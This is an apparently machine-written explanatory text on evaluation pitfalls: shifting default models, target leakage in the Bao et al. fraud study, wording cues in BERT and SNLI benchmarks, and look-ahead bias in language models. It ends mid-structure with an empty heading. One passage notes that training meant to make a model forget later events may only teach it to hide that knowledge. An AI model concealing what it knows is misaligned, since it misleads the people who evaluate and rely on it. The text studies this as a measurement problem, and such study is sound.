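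The relationship between house prices and foreclosures is far from linear. Suppose someone owes $90,000 on a $100,000 house and loses their job. If the house has risen to $110,000, they can sell it and pay off the loan. If it has fallen to $85,000, a sale leaves them $5,000 short, and foreclosure becomes much more likely. Data from a boom contain few borrowers who owe more than their house is worth, so a model fitted to those data may assign little extra risk to a small deposit.

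Gerardi and colleagues tested whether analysts could have measured how foreclosures respond to house prices. They fitted models to data available at the end of 2004, then predicted the outcomes of subprime loans in 2005–07 using the house prices that actually followed. The inputs included the loan type, the borrower's credit score, and an estimate of the current loan-to-value ratio, updated monthly as prices moved. The researchers conclude that an analyst who knew the future path of prices would have forecast a large increase in foreclosures from 2007.

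Models fitted to individual loans predicted a smaller increase in foreclosures than occurred, partly because loan-level data count a refinanced mortgage as a success. Suppose a borrower takes out a mortgage in 2001, refinances it in 2003 and again in 2005, and loses the house in 2007. A loan-level file contains two successful loans and one default, while a file that follows each owner from purchase to sale contains only a foreclosure. Gerardi and colleagues had an owner-level file for Massachusetts that also covered the housing downturn of the early 1990s, and models fitted to it gave better forecasts. As far as they could tell, the mortgage industry didn't widely use that file.

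Gerardi and colleagues also read what analysts wrote at the time. In August 2005, analysts at a large investment bank estimated that a typical pool of subprime loans would lose 17% if house prices fell by 5% over the life of the deal. When Gerardi and colleagues wrote their paper, market prices implied losses of 18.3%. The analysts had understood the danger but gave this "meltdown" scenario a probability of only 5%, while they gave a 50% probability to prices rising by 5%.

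### The same numbers under both accounts

Gerardi and colleagues tested whether lenders had visibly loosened their standards. They fitted a model to about two million loans from 1999 to 2004, of which 4.60% defaulted within a year, and applied it to about 1.5 million loans from 2005 and 2006. The model predicted a default rate of 4.55%, but the actual rate was 9.28%. Changes in the recorded characteristics therefore explained none of the increase in defaults in this comparison.

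This result is consistent with both accounts, because falling prices and weaker screening would each make borrowers with the same recorded characteristics default more often. Gerardi and colleagues acknowledge that their models often predicted too few defaults. They write that the cause could be either an unobserved decline in lending standards or a flaw in their model of house prices, and that no research had yet distinguished between the two.

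They did find that loans with a reported loan-to-value ratio of exactly 80% defaulted more often than loans with slightly higher or lower ratios. Many of these borrowers had apparently taken out a second mortgage that the investors' data didn't show, so the reported ratio was misleading and they owed far more than 80% of the home's value. These borrowers paid no extra interest on the first loan for the added risk. The hidden debt is more like a data error than the loss of soft information is, because a complete record of debts on the property would have revealed it.

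Rajan and colleagues tried to separate the explanations by adding the change in state house prices over the two years after each loan was made, which no lender could have known at the time. Adding it reduced the average error from 8.3 to 4.9 percentage points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 for 2006 loans. It made little difference for loans from 2001 to 2004, which is unsurprising because national house prices were still higher two years later.

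Falling house prices, rather than weaker screening, may explain some of the remaining errors. The model learned how prices affect default mostly from years of rising prices, so it probably underestimated the effect of a fall, and state averages understate the fall in some towns. Rajan and colleagues reply that prices fell for borrowers of every kind, while the errors were concentrated among those with low credit scores and little documentation. Their argument is reasonable for documentation, especially as low-documentation borrowers had higher scores and larger reported deposits on average. It is weaker for loan-to-value ratios, because borrowers with small deposits are the first to owe more than their homes are worth when prices fall.

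House prices better explain the scale of the losses on loans from 2005 and 2006. Weaker screening better explains why models were already too optimistic about loans made while prices were rising, and why lenders' interest rates came to depend so heavily on reported variables. The two may also have reinforced each other, since a borrower with an insecure income is more likely to need to sell during a downturn. Rajan and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it.

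### Mortgage models after the crisis

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, tested whether the problem was specific to the subprime boom. They took mortgages of all kinds made from 2004 to 2016, fitted a model to each year's loans and used it to predict defaults among the loans from every year. For home purchases, a logistic regression fitted to 2006 loans predicted 37% too few defaults among 2007 loans, and a regression fitted to 2007 loans predicted 363% too many among 2015 loans.

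The private securitisation that Rajan and colleagues blame had almost disappeared by 2009, but the errors continued. Kiefer and Mayock found that a model fitted to 2009 loans overpredicted purchase-loan defaults for 2015 by 42%, even when they supplied the later changes in house prices, unemployment and interest rates. Random forests, though more flexible, usually did worse than logistic regression. Kiefer and Mayock therefore find the securitisation explanation unsatisfying. Their results show that default models can fail without private securitisation, though it may still have contributed to the errors before 2007.

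They attribute the instability to changes in how the recorded variables relate to borrowers' later outcomes. The loan-to-value ratio is the clearest example. Among purchase loans from 2007, borrowers with almost no deposit were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than those who had borrowed less than 60% of the home's value. Among loans from 2016, the difference was 0.9 points.

Kiefer and Mayock compared the predicted number of defaults with the actual number, but did not compare how well the models ranked borrowers. In the subprime data, the predictions also became less informative about which borrowers would default. On a common measure of fit, the original model of Rajan and colleagues scored 7% on the loans it was fitted to, about 3% on loans from 2001, and about 1% on loans from 2006.

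In Kiefer and Mayock's tests, training on loans from both good and bad years generally made logistic regression more stable but did little for random forests. Rajan and colleagues warn that a longer history can make predictions worse by combining periods in which lenders behaved differently. Loans from a past recession can help a model predict defaults in the next one, but if lenders have since stopped interviewing applicants, those loans also understate the current risk of a low score.

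## Accounting fraud detection: recognising firms already seen

Testing on later loans could expose the subprime models' failure, but a fraud-detection model can do well even on later years if those years include companies from its training data. A model published in 2020 for detecting accounting fraud at US companies owed much of its apparent advantage to such companies. Its data and code were public, so an outsider could measure how much.

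### Predicting enforcement from annual accounts

In *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms*, Bao, Ke and colleagues (2020) tried to predict which listed companies had falsified their accounts. Their data file has 146,045 *firm-years* from 1991 to 2014, each covering one company's accounts for one financial year. The inputs are 28 raw figures, mostly from the accounts, such as total assets, inventories, long-term debt and the year-end share price. Earlier models mostly used ratios chosen by accounting experts.

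The labels come from Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Releases (AAERs), in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announces action over misstated accounts. The file has 413 such cases covering 964 firm-years, or about 0.7% of the total. An AAER is an imperfect sign of fraud. Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, notes that the SEC issued none specifically against Enron, perhaps because the company went bankrupt soon after its fraud came to light. The only case in the file linked to Enron is about Citigroup, which had helped Enron make borrowed money look like cash from operations.

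The model, RUSBoost, is a version of boosted trees. Because frauds are so rare, it randomly discards many non-fraud records before building each tree.

The researchers tested the model on each year from 2003 to 2008. For each test year, they trained it on data from 1991 up to two years earlier, because frauds take time to surface. They then counted the frauds among the 1% of companies with the highest scores, about 60 a year, since a regulator can investigate only a few. Over the six years they reported 16 fraudulent firm-years, a positive predictive value of 4.5%. Picking the same number of companies at random would find two or three, given the overall fraud rate in the data. A logistic regression on 14 financial ratios, based on earlier work by Dechow and colleagues, found nine, a positive predictive value of 2.63%.

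### How a model can learn the firm instead of the fraud

In this file, the average fraud lasted two years, and the longest tenth lasted about four years or more. If a random split puts 80% of the records in training, a test record from a two-year fraud has an 80% chance of having its other year in the training data. For a four-year fraud, the chance of having at least one other year there is over 99%. Bao and colleagues avoided random splits, but a long fraud can still begin before a two-year gap between the training and test periods and end after it.

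A company's raw figures tend to change slowly, so together they can identify it from year to year. Suppose a company has 212 million shares, $4.1 billion in assets and unusually small inventories. A few yes/no tests in a decision tree can separate it from almost every other company. If its 2000 and 2001 accounts are labelled as fraud, the model learns to associate these figures with fraud, and gives the similar 2003 accounts a high score too. The score would be just as high if the company had stopped cheating in 2002, and what the model learned would not help it detect fraud at a company with different figures.

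Bao and colleagues themselves warned that a flexible model may be better than logistic regression at fitting a fraudulent firm rather than a fraudulent firm-year. Logistic regression gives each input one weight, so it can't easily single out one company. A test containing the same fraudulent firms as the training data could therefore exaggerate the advantage of boosted trees.

The company's identity is a shortcut feature here, because the model is meant to detect new frauds. Target leakage also occurs, but through the training labels rather than through the inputs as in the LendingClub case. Someone scoring a company in 2003 could not have known that the SEC would later declare its 2000 accounts fraudulent.

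As a safeguard, the researchers relabelled a fraud's training years as non-fraud when the fraud covered years in both the training and test periods. They acknowledged that this mislabels some of the training data. But Gow found that the SEC never issued an AAER before the last year of the fraud it concerned, so a user at the time would have had the same labels.

### Seventeen cases with two identifiers

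To apply the safeguard, the program set fraud labels in the training data to zero if their case numbers also appeared in the test year. Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, found that 17 of the 413 cases had two different numbers.

One of them was the car-parts maker Delphi. The SEC's case number 2504, from 2006, covers Delphi's accounts for 2000 to 2004. The researchers had dropped the 2002 record from the data file because it lacked a figure for long-term debt issuance. The file gives the case number as 25041 before the gap and 25042 after it. The program searched the training data for 25042 and found no match, so Delphi's 2000 and 2001 accounts kept their fraud labels. The model then flagged Delphi in 2003 and 2004, and both years counted as successes.

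Walker asked the researchers about the second number before publishing. Ke replied that they treated years as part of the same serial fraud only if they had the same case number and were consecutive in the sample. The article hadn't mentioned that the years had to be consecutive, and this condition doesn't fit the purpose of the safeguard, because Delphi is still the same company when a debt figure is missing. The researchers also treated missing values inconsistently. They replaced gaps in four other fields with zeros, so a gap in one of those would not have split a case.

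Ten of the 16 published successes came from these 17 cases. Walker first ran the original program on the original data and found 15 successes instead of 16, a difference he couldn't explain. He then restored the SEC's case numbers and ran it again, changing nothing else:

| Successes by test year | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | All years | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
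| Published | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 4.5% |
| Walker's re-run | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 4.2% |
| Re-run with SEC case numbers | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 2.5% |

On a like-for-like comparison, the identifiers therefore account for a drop from 15 to 9 successes. Walker concludes that the older regression, at 2.63%, outperforms boosted trees. But both models have nine successes, so it is safer to call this a tie, since one more fraud in either list would put that model ahead.

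Gow later recreated the double numbering in about 14 lines of code and matched all but one of Walker's 17 cases. The exception was a company with two AAERs covering some of the same years. The researchers' data-preparation program keeps only one AAER for each firm-year, and Gow describes the choice as essentially random. Matching by case number also fails to link two separate cases against the same company. Matching on the permanent company identifier, which was also in the file, would have caught both problems.

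### The reply and the erratum

In *A Response to “Critique of an Article on Machine Learning”*, Bao, Ke and colleagues (2021) re-examined the missing values and the serial frauds and reported finding no evidence that either changed the article's conclusions. Walker (2021) writes in *Rejoinder to the Critique of an Article on Machine Learning* that they objected that he had not re-tuned the number of trees after changing the training labels, and that he had reported only one of their test periods. They also argued that the SEC's case number could be the wrong way to define a serial fraud, for example when some event exposes the fraud during the training period, years before the SEC acts.

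The last point has some merit, because if a newspaper exposes a fraud in 2003, an analyst in 2005 can reasonably treat the earlier accounts as fraudulent. But Gow objects that the model was supposed to predict AAERs from financial statements, and news of a likely future AAER is additional information. There is also no reason to expect a missing debt figure to coincide with the exposure of a fraud.

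Re-tuning raised the total only from Walker's nine successes to ten, still far below 16. On the test period, Walker replied that the original article had called 2003–2008 its primary sample. Extending the test to 2014 gave both boosted trees and the regression three more successes.

In 2022 the same researchers published an erratum in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, where the original article had appeared. They said that they had intended to relabel every fraud spanning the two periods, but that an error had left about 10% of these cases unchanged and improved the model's results. Gow compares the corrected figures with the original ones. The third column of the table shows NDCG, which is higher when a model puts frauds near the top of its list.

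| Model, tested on 2003–2008 | AUC | NDCG, top 1% | Frauds found in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, as published | 0.725 | 0.049 | 16 |
| Boosted trees, corrected | 0.7228 | 0.0237 | 10 |
| Logistic regression, as published | 0.672 | 0.028 | 9 |
| Logistic regression, corrected | about 0.671 | 0.0273 | 8 |

The regression's corrected AUC is inferred from the erratum, which reports that boosted trees scored 7.7% better than the regression. The correction removed six successes from boosted trees but only one from the regression, which is consistent with the researchers' warning about flexible models. On NDCG, boosted trees went from 75% better than the regression to 13% worse.

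The erratum gives more weight to the years 2003 to 2005, when boosted trees still had the higher NDCG. Gow objects that choosing a period after seeing the results weakens the test. An earlier draft of the article had already used those three years, but the AAERs available then ended in 2010.

### Why the AUC hardly moved

The AUC weights every pair of one fraudulent and one honest company equally, wherever they are in the ranking. It is therefore the share of honest companies that score lower than a fraudulent one, averaged over all fraudulent companies.

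Suppose 6,000 companies file accounts in a test year, 50 of them fraudulent, and the model recognises one of the 50 from its training data and ranks it 30th, above about 99.5% of the honest companies. After the label is corrected, the company drops to 600th, above about 90% of them. That share falls by 0.095, but the AUC averages it over all 50 frauds, so the AUC falls by only 0.0019. After the actual correction, boosted trees had six fewer successes over six years, about one a year, and their AUC fell by 0.0022.

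A regulator who can investigate 60 companies notices a much larger change, because the company ranked 600th never gets investigated. NDCG, short for "normalized discounted cumulative gain", reflects this. In its usual form, each fraud among the top k companies earns 1 / log₂(rank + 1) points, and frauds further down earn nothing. The total is then divided by the highest possible total, which a model earns by ranking all the frauds first. In the example, that maximum is about 12.9. If the model originally has frauds at ranks 20 and 30 and no others in the top 60, its NDCG is

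(0.228 + 0.202) / 12.9 = 0.033

Losing the fraud at rank 30 nearly halves the score, to 0.018, because the model had found only two frauds.

Memorised companies also tend to distort the ranking most at the top. A model that has closely fitted a company's earlier accounts gives that company's later accounts a very high score, which puts it among the companies a regulator would investigate first.

Bao, Ke and colleagues call NDCG more useful to regulators than AUC in *Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection*, their summary on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. But their data sheet shows that they chose the number of trees by AUC, training on 1991–1999 and checking the result on 2001. A builder who tunes a model this way could easily miss a problem confined to the top of the list. Boosted trees still had a higher AUC after the correction, so they may still be better at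 ranking thousands of companies, but the correction removed the evidence that they are better at picking the 60 to investigate.

### An error or a decision

Both sides now accept that the safeguard missed some cases and that this inflated the results, but they disagree about how it happened. The erratum describes a coding error. Walker (2022) replies in *Erroneous Erratum to Accounting Fraud Article* that the code worked and the fault was in the data, where someone had given the cases second numbers. He asked the journal to investigate possible research misconduct.

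Gow also finds it hard to see how the double numbering could have been accidental, and notes that the 2021 reply defended it. He argues for retracting the article, which would not require a finding of misconduct, and possibly publishing a corrected version. He adds that similar problems are probably common in accounting research, and that this one was discovered only because the journal requires researchers to share data and code.

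The journal investigated, but the only public description of its report comes from a critic, Daniel Klein, chief editor of *Econ Journal Watch*, which had published Walker's articles. According to Klein (2023), in *Journal of Accounting Research's Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation*, the reviewers the journal quoted judged that misconduct had not been definitively established, and the senior editors agreed and closed the case in June 2023. Klein objects that the report never examines how the cases came to have two numbers. As of his article in September 2023, the original paper had an erratum but had not been retracted.

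Ke's email describes the double numbering as a rule, so a coding slip is unlikely. But the researchers could have chosen the rule by honest mistake, and the published evidence doesn't show that they chose it to improve their results. Their intent doesn't affect the re-run or the corrected scores.

### Using only the labels known at the time

Even a perfect version of the safeguard would leave many labels in the training data that nobody had at the time, because it applies only to frauds that continue into the test year. Suppose a company falsified its accounts in 2000 and 2001, then stopped, and the SEC acted in 2006. A model trained for the 2003 test would still receive both fraud labels. A two-year gap is too short to prevent this. Gow reports that an earlier draft of the 2020 article put the average delay between a fraud and its AAER at five years.

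In *Financial misstatement detection*, Zavitsanos, Spyropoulou and colleagues (2021) built a test that accounts for when misstatements become known. They used 32,443 annual reports from 1998 to 2008, about 1% of which contained a misstatement. They trained each model on three years of reports and tested it on the next year's. In one version, the labels came from Audit Analytics, a commercial database that lists the date a company corrected each report. If that date was later than the test year, the researchers changed the training label from misstated to correct.

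This changed almost 40% of the positive training labels. For the 2003 test, only about half of the misstatements in 2002 reports were known, compared with about 70% for 2001 and 80% for 2000. The most recent accounts, which should be most like the test accounts, therefore had the least reliable labels.

The researchers scored models by *R-precision*, the share of a model's R highest-ranked reports that are misstated, where R is the total number of misstated reports in the test year. In 2003 the database listed 41 misstated reports out of 2,843, so random guessing would score about 1.4%.

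When Zavitsanos and colleagues used all the labels, models that read the managers' discussion section of each report did much better than models that used financial figures. The researchers suspected that the text models were learning words unique to certain companies, such as product names, rather than signs of misstatement. A model trained only on the company's name did almost as well as the model trained on the full text.

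Performance with text fell sharply once the training data contained only labels known at the time. Models using text, financial figures or both then scored similarly low. The drop only partly measures how much the models had relied on company names, because changing 40% of the positive labels also left fewer examples of misstatement to learn from. A real user would have faced the same shortage. Leaving the two most recent years out of the training data lowered performance further. The researchers suggest business conditions may have changed too much over the longer gap.

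### Splitting the data by firm

The name-only model got a good score from company identity alone, but that score doesn't measure how well a model can detect fraud at a company it has never seen. To measure this, a builder has to keep each company's records entirely in training or entirely in testing. One way is to sort the companies at random into five groups, train on four groups' accounts up to 2001, test on the fifth group's accounts for 2003, and rotate until every group has been tested. Delphi's 2003 accounts would then be tested only on a model that hadn't been trained on earlier Delphi accounts, whatever case numbers the file contained.

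Splitting by firm is a stricter test than the model will face in use, because a regulator's model will already have been trained on earlier accounts from nearly every company it scores, with whatever labels were available. To estimate its performance, the builder should keep those companies in the training data but use only labels known on the test date. Comparing this result with the result from a split by firm can show how much the model depends on recognising companies. A builder who splits by firm still needs to check the dates, because the training data could include fraud labels for other companies whose frauds had not been discovered by the test date.

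The same precaution applies to loan data when a borrower has several loans or a mortgage has a separate record for each month. A random split would put records from the same borrower in both the training and test sets, so the builder should split by borrower.

Comparisons since the dispute give little reason to assume that a more flexible model will detect more fraud. Walker's doctoral dissertation, *Machine Learning and Corporate Fraud Detection* (2021), compared XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, with earlier models on AAER cases. The seven-variable logistic regression that Dechow and colleagues published in 2011 still performed well. Among the companies with the highest scores, ranking by sales growth alone did about as well as the more complicated methods.

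*Is machine learning really effective in detecting corporate fraud?* compared nine machine-learning models with logistic regression on 48,746 firm-years from Chinese listed companies and reported mixed results. Frauds made up 6,790 of those firm-years (14%), versus 0.7% in the US data, so positive predictive values from the two countries are not comparable.

*ERP-RiskBench* (2026), which covers fraud in companies' internal transaction records, criticises studies that prepare their data before splitting it. If a builder balances the classes by copying each fraud record ten times and then splits the file at random, copies of the same record will almost certainly end up in both the training and test sets. The model can recognise these copies even more easily than another year's accounts from the same company. *ERP-RiskBench* therefore does all resampling and input selection within the training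 data, and also tests how much the results depend on how the data is split.

*AuditFraudBench* (2026) uses AAERs to match companies' original filings with later corrected versions for the same period. Because the same company appears in both versions, its identity could be less useful to a model, which would have to use differences between the filings. Those differences could include signs that a document is a correction, such as its date or a note about restated figures. Testing whether a model can detect the misstatement itself would require removing these signs.

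## Text models that answer from wording cues or remembered outcomes

Text models can also score well without doing the intended task, just as a fraud model can by recognising a company. Some have passed language tests by relying on telltale words instead of following an argument. Large language models learn from huge collections of text, which can include what happened to a company after the date of the document they are given. A correct answer about a past case adds the same amount to the accuracy score whether the model predicted the outcome or remembered it.

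### An argument test that BERT passed without the argument

Each item in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible assumptions, or "warrants". The model has to pick the warrant that connects the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

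In the best of 20 training runs, the language model BERT got 77% of the items right on a test of understanding arguments. People without training averaged 80%, and all but one of the systems in an earlier competition had scored 60% or less. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found BERT's score suspicious because the items require outside knowledge that nobody had given it, such as how redirects affect consumer choice.

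The word "not" often pointed to the correct answer. In 64% of all items, only one of the two warrants contained it, and that warrant was correct 61% of the time. In the test items, though, it was correct only 52% of the time, so "not" can't explain the 77% by itself. Other common words, such as "is" and "do", were also weak cues. BERT relied on "not" less than a simpler model did, which suggests that BERT had learned to combine several weak cues.

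Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claim or the reason. Its best run still reached 71%. Adding the reason raised this to 75%, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73%. They added the two gains to 71% and concluded that cues accounted for the entire 77%. This is weak evidence because it relies on best runs and assumes that the gains add up.

Their mirrored test is more convincing. For every item, they added a copy with the claim reversed, which makes the other warrant correct. For example, when the reversed claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. A model that ignores the claim picks the same warrant both times and is right exactly once, so cues in the warrants alone can't raise its accuracy above 50%. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% on this test, and its best run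 reached 53%.

Mirroring removes only the cues in the warrants. When Niven and Kao also trained models on reversed claims, the models again scored above chance, which the researchers attribute to patterns that combined the claim's wording with the warrant's.

### Judging a conclusion without reading the premise

Researchers had found a similar problem a year earlier in *natural language inference*. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For the widely used Stanford data set, SNLI, paid online workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every premise.

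*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that the workers who wrote sentences for the SNLI dataset took predictable shortcuts. To contradict a caption, they often added "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping. To write a sentence that had to be true, they used more general words, such as "animal" instead of "dog". The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example did the same. A simple word-counting classifier that never saw the captions got 67% of the SNLI test items right, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer.

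Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten data sets. Their model, which saw only the hypothesis, beat the most common answer on six of them. These four show the range:

| Data set | Most common answer | Hypothesis only | Best published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (workers wrote the hypotheses) | 34% | 69% | 89% |
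| SPR (generated from existing annotations) | 65% | 87% | 81% |
| SciTail (school science questions) | 60% | 67% | 77% |
| SICK (rules altered existing sentences) | 57% | 57% | 85% |

Without the premise, the model beat the best published result on SPR but gave only the most common answer on SICK. Its relative gains were largest on data sets where workers had written the hypotheses, but Poliak and colleagues found no general link between how a data set was built and how well the model did without the premise.

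Gururangan and colleagues also divided the SNLI test items into "easy" ones, which the word-counting classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93% on the easy items and 73% on the hard ones. It must have used the premise to score that well on the hard items, but its overall score of 87% made it look better at inference than it was. Deleting the easy items from the training data doesn't necessarily help. For example, removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word only in the other two classes, where it becomes a new cue.

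These results describe models from 2018 and 2019 and don't show how often current language models rely on such cues. In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that large models often do, but their experiments use a model with 3.2 million parameters and artificial data with planted shortcuts. In one task, predicting regulatory compliance from high revenue gave the right answer for most training records, but the true rule required a high margin and low debt. With ordinary training, the model averaged 69% accuracy across three such tasks, which shows that a small model can learn a planted shortcut. The newer evidence on large models in finance is about remembered outcomes instead.

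### How a remembered default becomes a prediction

A language model learns by predicting the next word in its training text. If that text includes thousands of articles about a retailer's bankruptcy, the model learns to connect the retailer's name with bankruptcy. Suppose a bank later gives the model the retailer's annual report from a year before the bankruptcy and asks whether the company will default. The report contains no information from after it was written, but the model may still answer "yes" because the name and date match a bankruptcy described in its training text.

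Economists call this *look-ahead bias*. Checking when each input was recorded would not reveal it, because the information is in the model's weights. An out-of-time test can also miss it if the "later" loans date from before the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its training text ends.

A small amount of recall can raise a score considerably. Suppose a model's real ability to rank borrowers corresponds to an AUC of 0.70, but it remembers what happened to 30% of them. It puts the defaulters it remembers at the top and the payers it remembers at the bottom. A random pair of one defaulter and one payer is then certain to be in the right order unless the model remembers neither, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The measured AUC is

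0.51 + 0.49 × 0.70 = 0.85

On new borrowers, the AUC falls back to 0.70.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested directly what OpenAI's GPT-4o remembers. The version they used has a knowledge cutoff of October 2023. They gave it only the name of an economic series and a date, and asked for the value. The table shows its average errors for months before the cutoff, starting in 1990, and for October 2023 to February 2025:

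| Series | Average error before the cutoff | Average error after it |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| Monthly change in jobs | 0.00% (last ten years only) | 97.4% |

GPT-4o also reproduced some closing levels of the S&P 500 index exactly and could date *Wall Street Journal* front pages from their headlines. It recalled individual share prices better for prominent companies and recent years. A backtest on large, well-known borrowers is therefore probably more exposed to remembered outcomes than one on small firms.

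Memory can affect a forecast without the model stating a remembered number. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, write the outcome as

Y = μ(X, I) + ε

Here μ is the best possible prediction from the text X and the information I available at the time, and ε is the part nobody could have predicted. If a model's predictions are correlated with ε, the model must be using information from later. They therefore chose very close elections, whose outcomes are almost entirely ε.

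Sarkar and Vafa gave Meta's Llama 2 model the biographies of both candidates in 732 races for the US House of Representatives from 2014 to 2022. Even in races decided by between 0.5% and 2% of the vote, the model named the winner 70–80% of the time. Memory is a likely explanation, but the biographies came from Ballotpedia, and any updated after the election could have revealed the winner. They report that the base model's training text ended in September 2022, before that year's election, so a separate score for 2022 would help distinguish memory from clues in the biographies.

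Their other test doesn't have this problem. They took the opening remarks of 1,000 company earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked the model to predict each company's risks for 2020. The model mentioned "COVID-19", a term that did not exist when the calls took place, in 6.8% of its answers. It mentioned a pandemic or disease outbreak in 8.0%, compared with 2.2% when the researchers gave it calls from 2018 and asked about 2019.

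Using the model only to process documents doesn't avoid the problem either. Listing the "risks" in a 2007 annual report requires judgement, and a model trained on text about the 2008 crisis may pick out the risks that came true. Lopez-Lira and colleagues consider extracting names or reported figures mostly safe, because later events don't change the right answer. They also found information about inflation and unemployment in *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. A lender that feeds embeddings of company reports into its own logistic regression could therefore bring future information into its default model.

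### Telling the model to ignore the future

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore later information. Sarkar and Vafa's prompt told the model to consider only information up to the earnings call. Without that instruction, mentions of COVID-19 rose from 6.8% to 12.2% of answers, so the instruction roughly halved the visible leakage. But when Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth would exceed 2.5% in each quarter, it was right 97.6% of the time before 2010 and 98.0% afterwards.

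The model was right only 40% of the time for quarters after its real cutoff. That period contains five complete quarters, so the 40% is probably two right answers out of five. The small sample makes that figure unreliable, but it doesn't weaken the comparison between 97.6% and 98.0%.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also argue that a drop in accuracy would not prove that the instruction had worked. The model might be forecasting without its later knowledge or imitating a less informed forecaster, and we couldn't tell which from its answers alone. Further training meant to make a model "forget" the future has the same problem, because it may only teach the model not to reveal what it knows.

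Recent work tries to enforce the date limit more strictly. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits a model's explanation of its forecast into single claims, dates each one and keeps only those that were already public. Accuracy fell by different amounts across tasks, depending on how much each relied on later information. This check can catch a later fact that the model cites, but it could miss remembered information that influences the forecast without appearing in the explanation.

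*TEMPO* (2026) trains models to use only information from before a specified cutoff date. Before this training, recent versions of Alibaba's Qwen models quoted later closing prices when ranking stocks, despite a cutoff in the prompt. Letting a model search only documents dated before the cutoff often made this problem worse, because the search still returned later material. When the task was to predict basketball players' salaries, the search returned the contracts themselves.

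*TEMPO*'s training reduced measured leakage to 0.6–3.7%. On the stock task, the models were still 27–31% more accurate than in a control test on events that happened after their training ended. *TEMPO* takes this gap as proof of genuine prediction, but memory that the leakage measure missed could also produce it, because the control events were new to the models.

### Removing names

If a model uses a company's name to recall what happened to its shares, removing the name should make recall harder. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, tested this with GPT-3.5, whose training text ended in September 2021. They had the model judge whether each headline was good or bad news for a company's shares, then simulated buying after good news and betting against the shares after bad news, holding each position for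 about a day. In a second version, they replaced the company's name and main products with "Blahblahblah".

They used 129,431 headlines collected from the web, covering companies of all sizes, and 181,908 Thomson Reuters headlines about large US companies. Average returns are in basis points (hundredths of a percent) per day, before trading costs:

| Headlines | Names kept | Names removed | p-value of difference |
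|---|---|---|---|
| Web, January 2015–September 2021 | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters, January 2015–September 2021 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.017 |
| Web, October 2021–December 2022 | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters, October 2021–December 2022 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.064 |

Removing company names raised returns in the training period, when it should have lowered them if the model had been profiting from its memory. Glasserman and Lin attribute this to a *distraction effect*, in which the model's general knowledge about a company interferes with its reading of the headline. Their example is the news that the drug maker Pfizer would buy its competitor Allergan for $160 billion, which raised Allergan's shares by 6%. GPT-3.5 called the news bad for Allergan when the headline included the company's name, and good when the name was removed. Its negative answer may have been influenced by the deal's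 collapse six months later.

Removing names improved returns without making the model right more often. On the Thomson Reuters headlines from the training period, the published proportions imply that 51% of its positive and negative calls were correct with names and 50% without. But without names it made fewer calls and avoided some of the most expensive mistakes. After the cutoff, none of the differences was statistically significant at the 5% level, although the one for large companies came close.

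The experiment also can't show that removing names eliminated look-ahead bias. The altered Allergan headline still named Pfizer and gave the price of the deal, which is enough to identify Allergan. If the model still recognised some of the companies, both sets of returns partly reflect remembered outcomes, and the comparison measures only the difference between them.

Longer documents are harder to anonymize. Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from segments of 100 earnings calls, and GPT-4 still identified 70% of the companies. Removing product names as well lowered this only to 61%. When they removed years and months from another 1,000 calls, GPT-4's guesses of the year had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual years.

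Lopez-Lira and colleagues tried a more thorough method, *entity neutering*, which uses a language model to remove names, numbers, places and dates. GPT-4o still recognised one masked call as one from the furniture company Ethan Allen in the first quarter of 2018. The remaining text mentioned design centres, a retail division and a change in tax law. GPT-4o also identified every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and more than 85% of the calls from each of the seven most prominent US technology companies. Masking may work better for less prominent companies.

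With partial masking, a default test would still overstate the model's performance. In the earlier example, if masking cuts the share of borrowers the model remembers from 30% to 10%, the measured AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.76, still above the true 0.70. A model's failure to name a company also doesn't prove that the text is safe, because the model may still recognise the industry and the year, and remember that many retailers failed then.

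Removing details can also remove legitimate information. Sarkar and Vafa point out that "slow and steady" may mean something different for a manufacturer than for a technology firm. A credit analyst needs the figures that entity neutering deletes, such as debt and interest payments. According to Lopez-Lira and colleagues, an earlier study of entity neutering found that masked text predicted returns about as well as the original. That suggests masking can remove little of what a model needs to judge tone, but a default model depends more on exact amounts.

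### Models that stop at a fixed date

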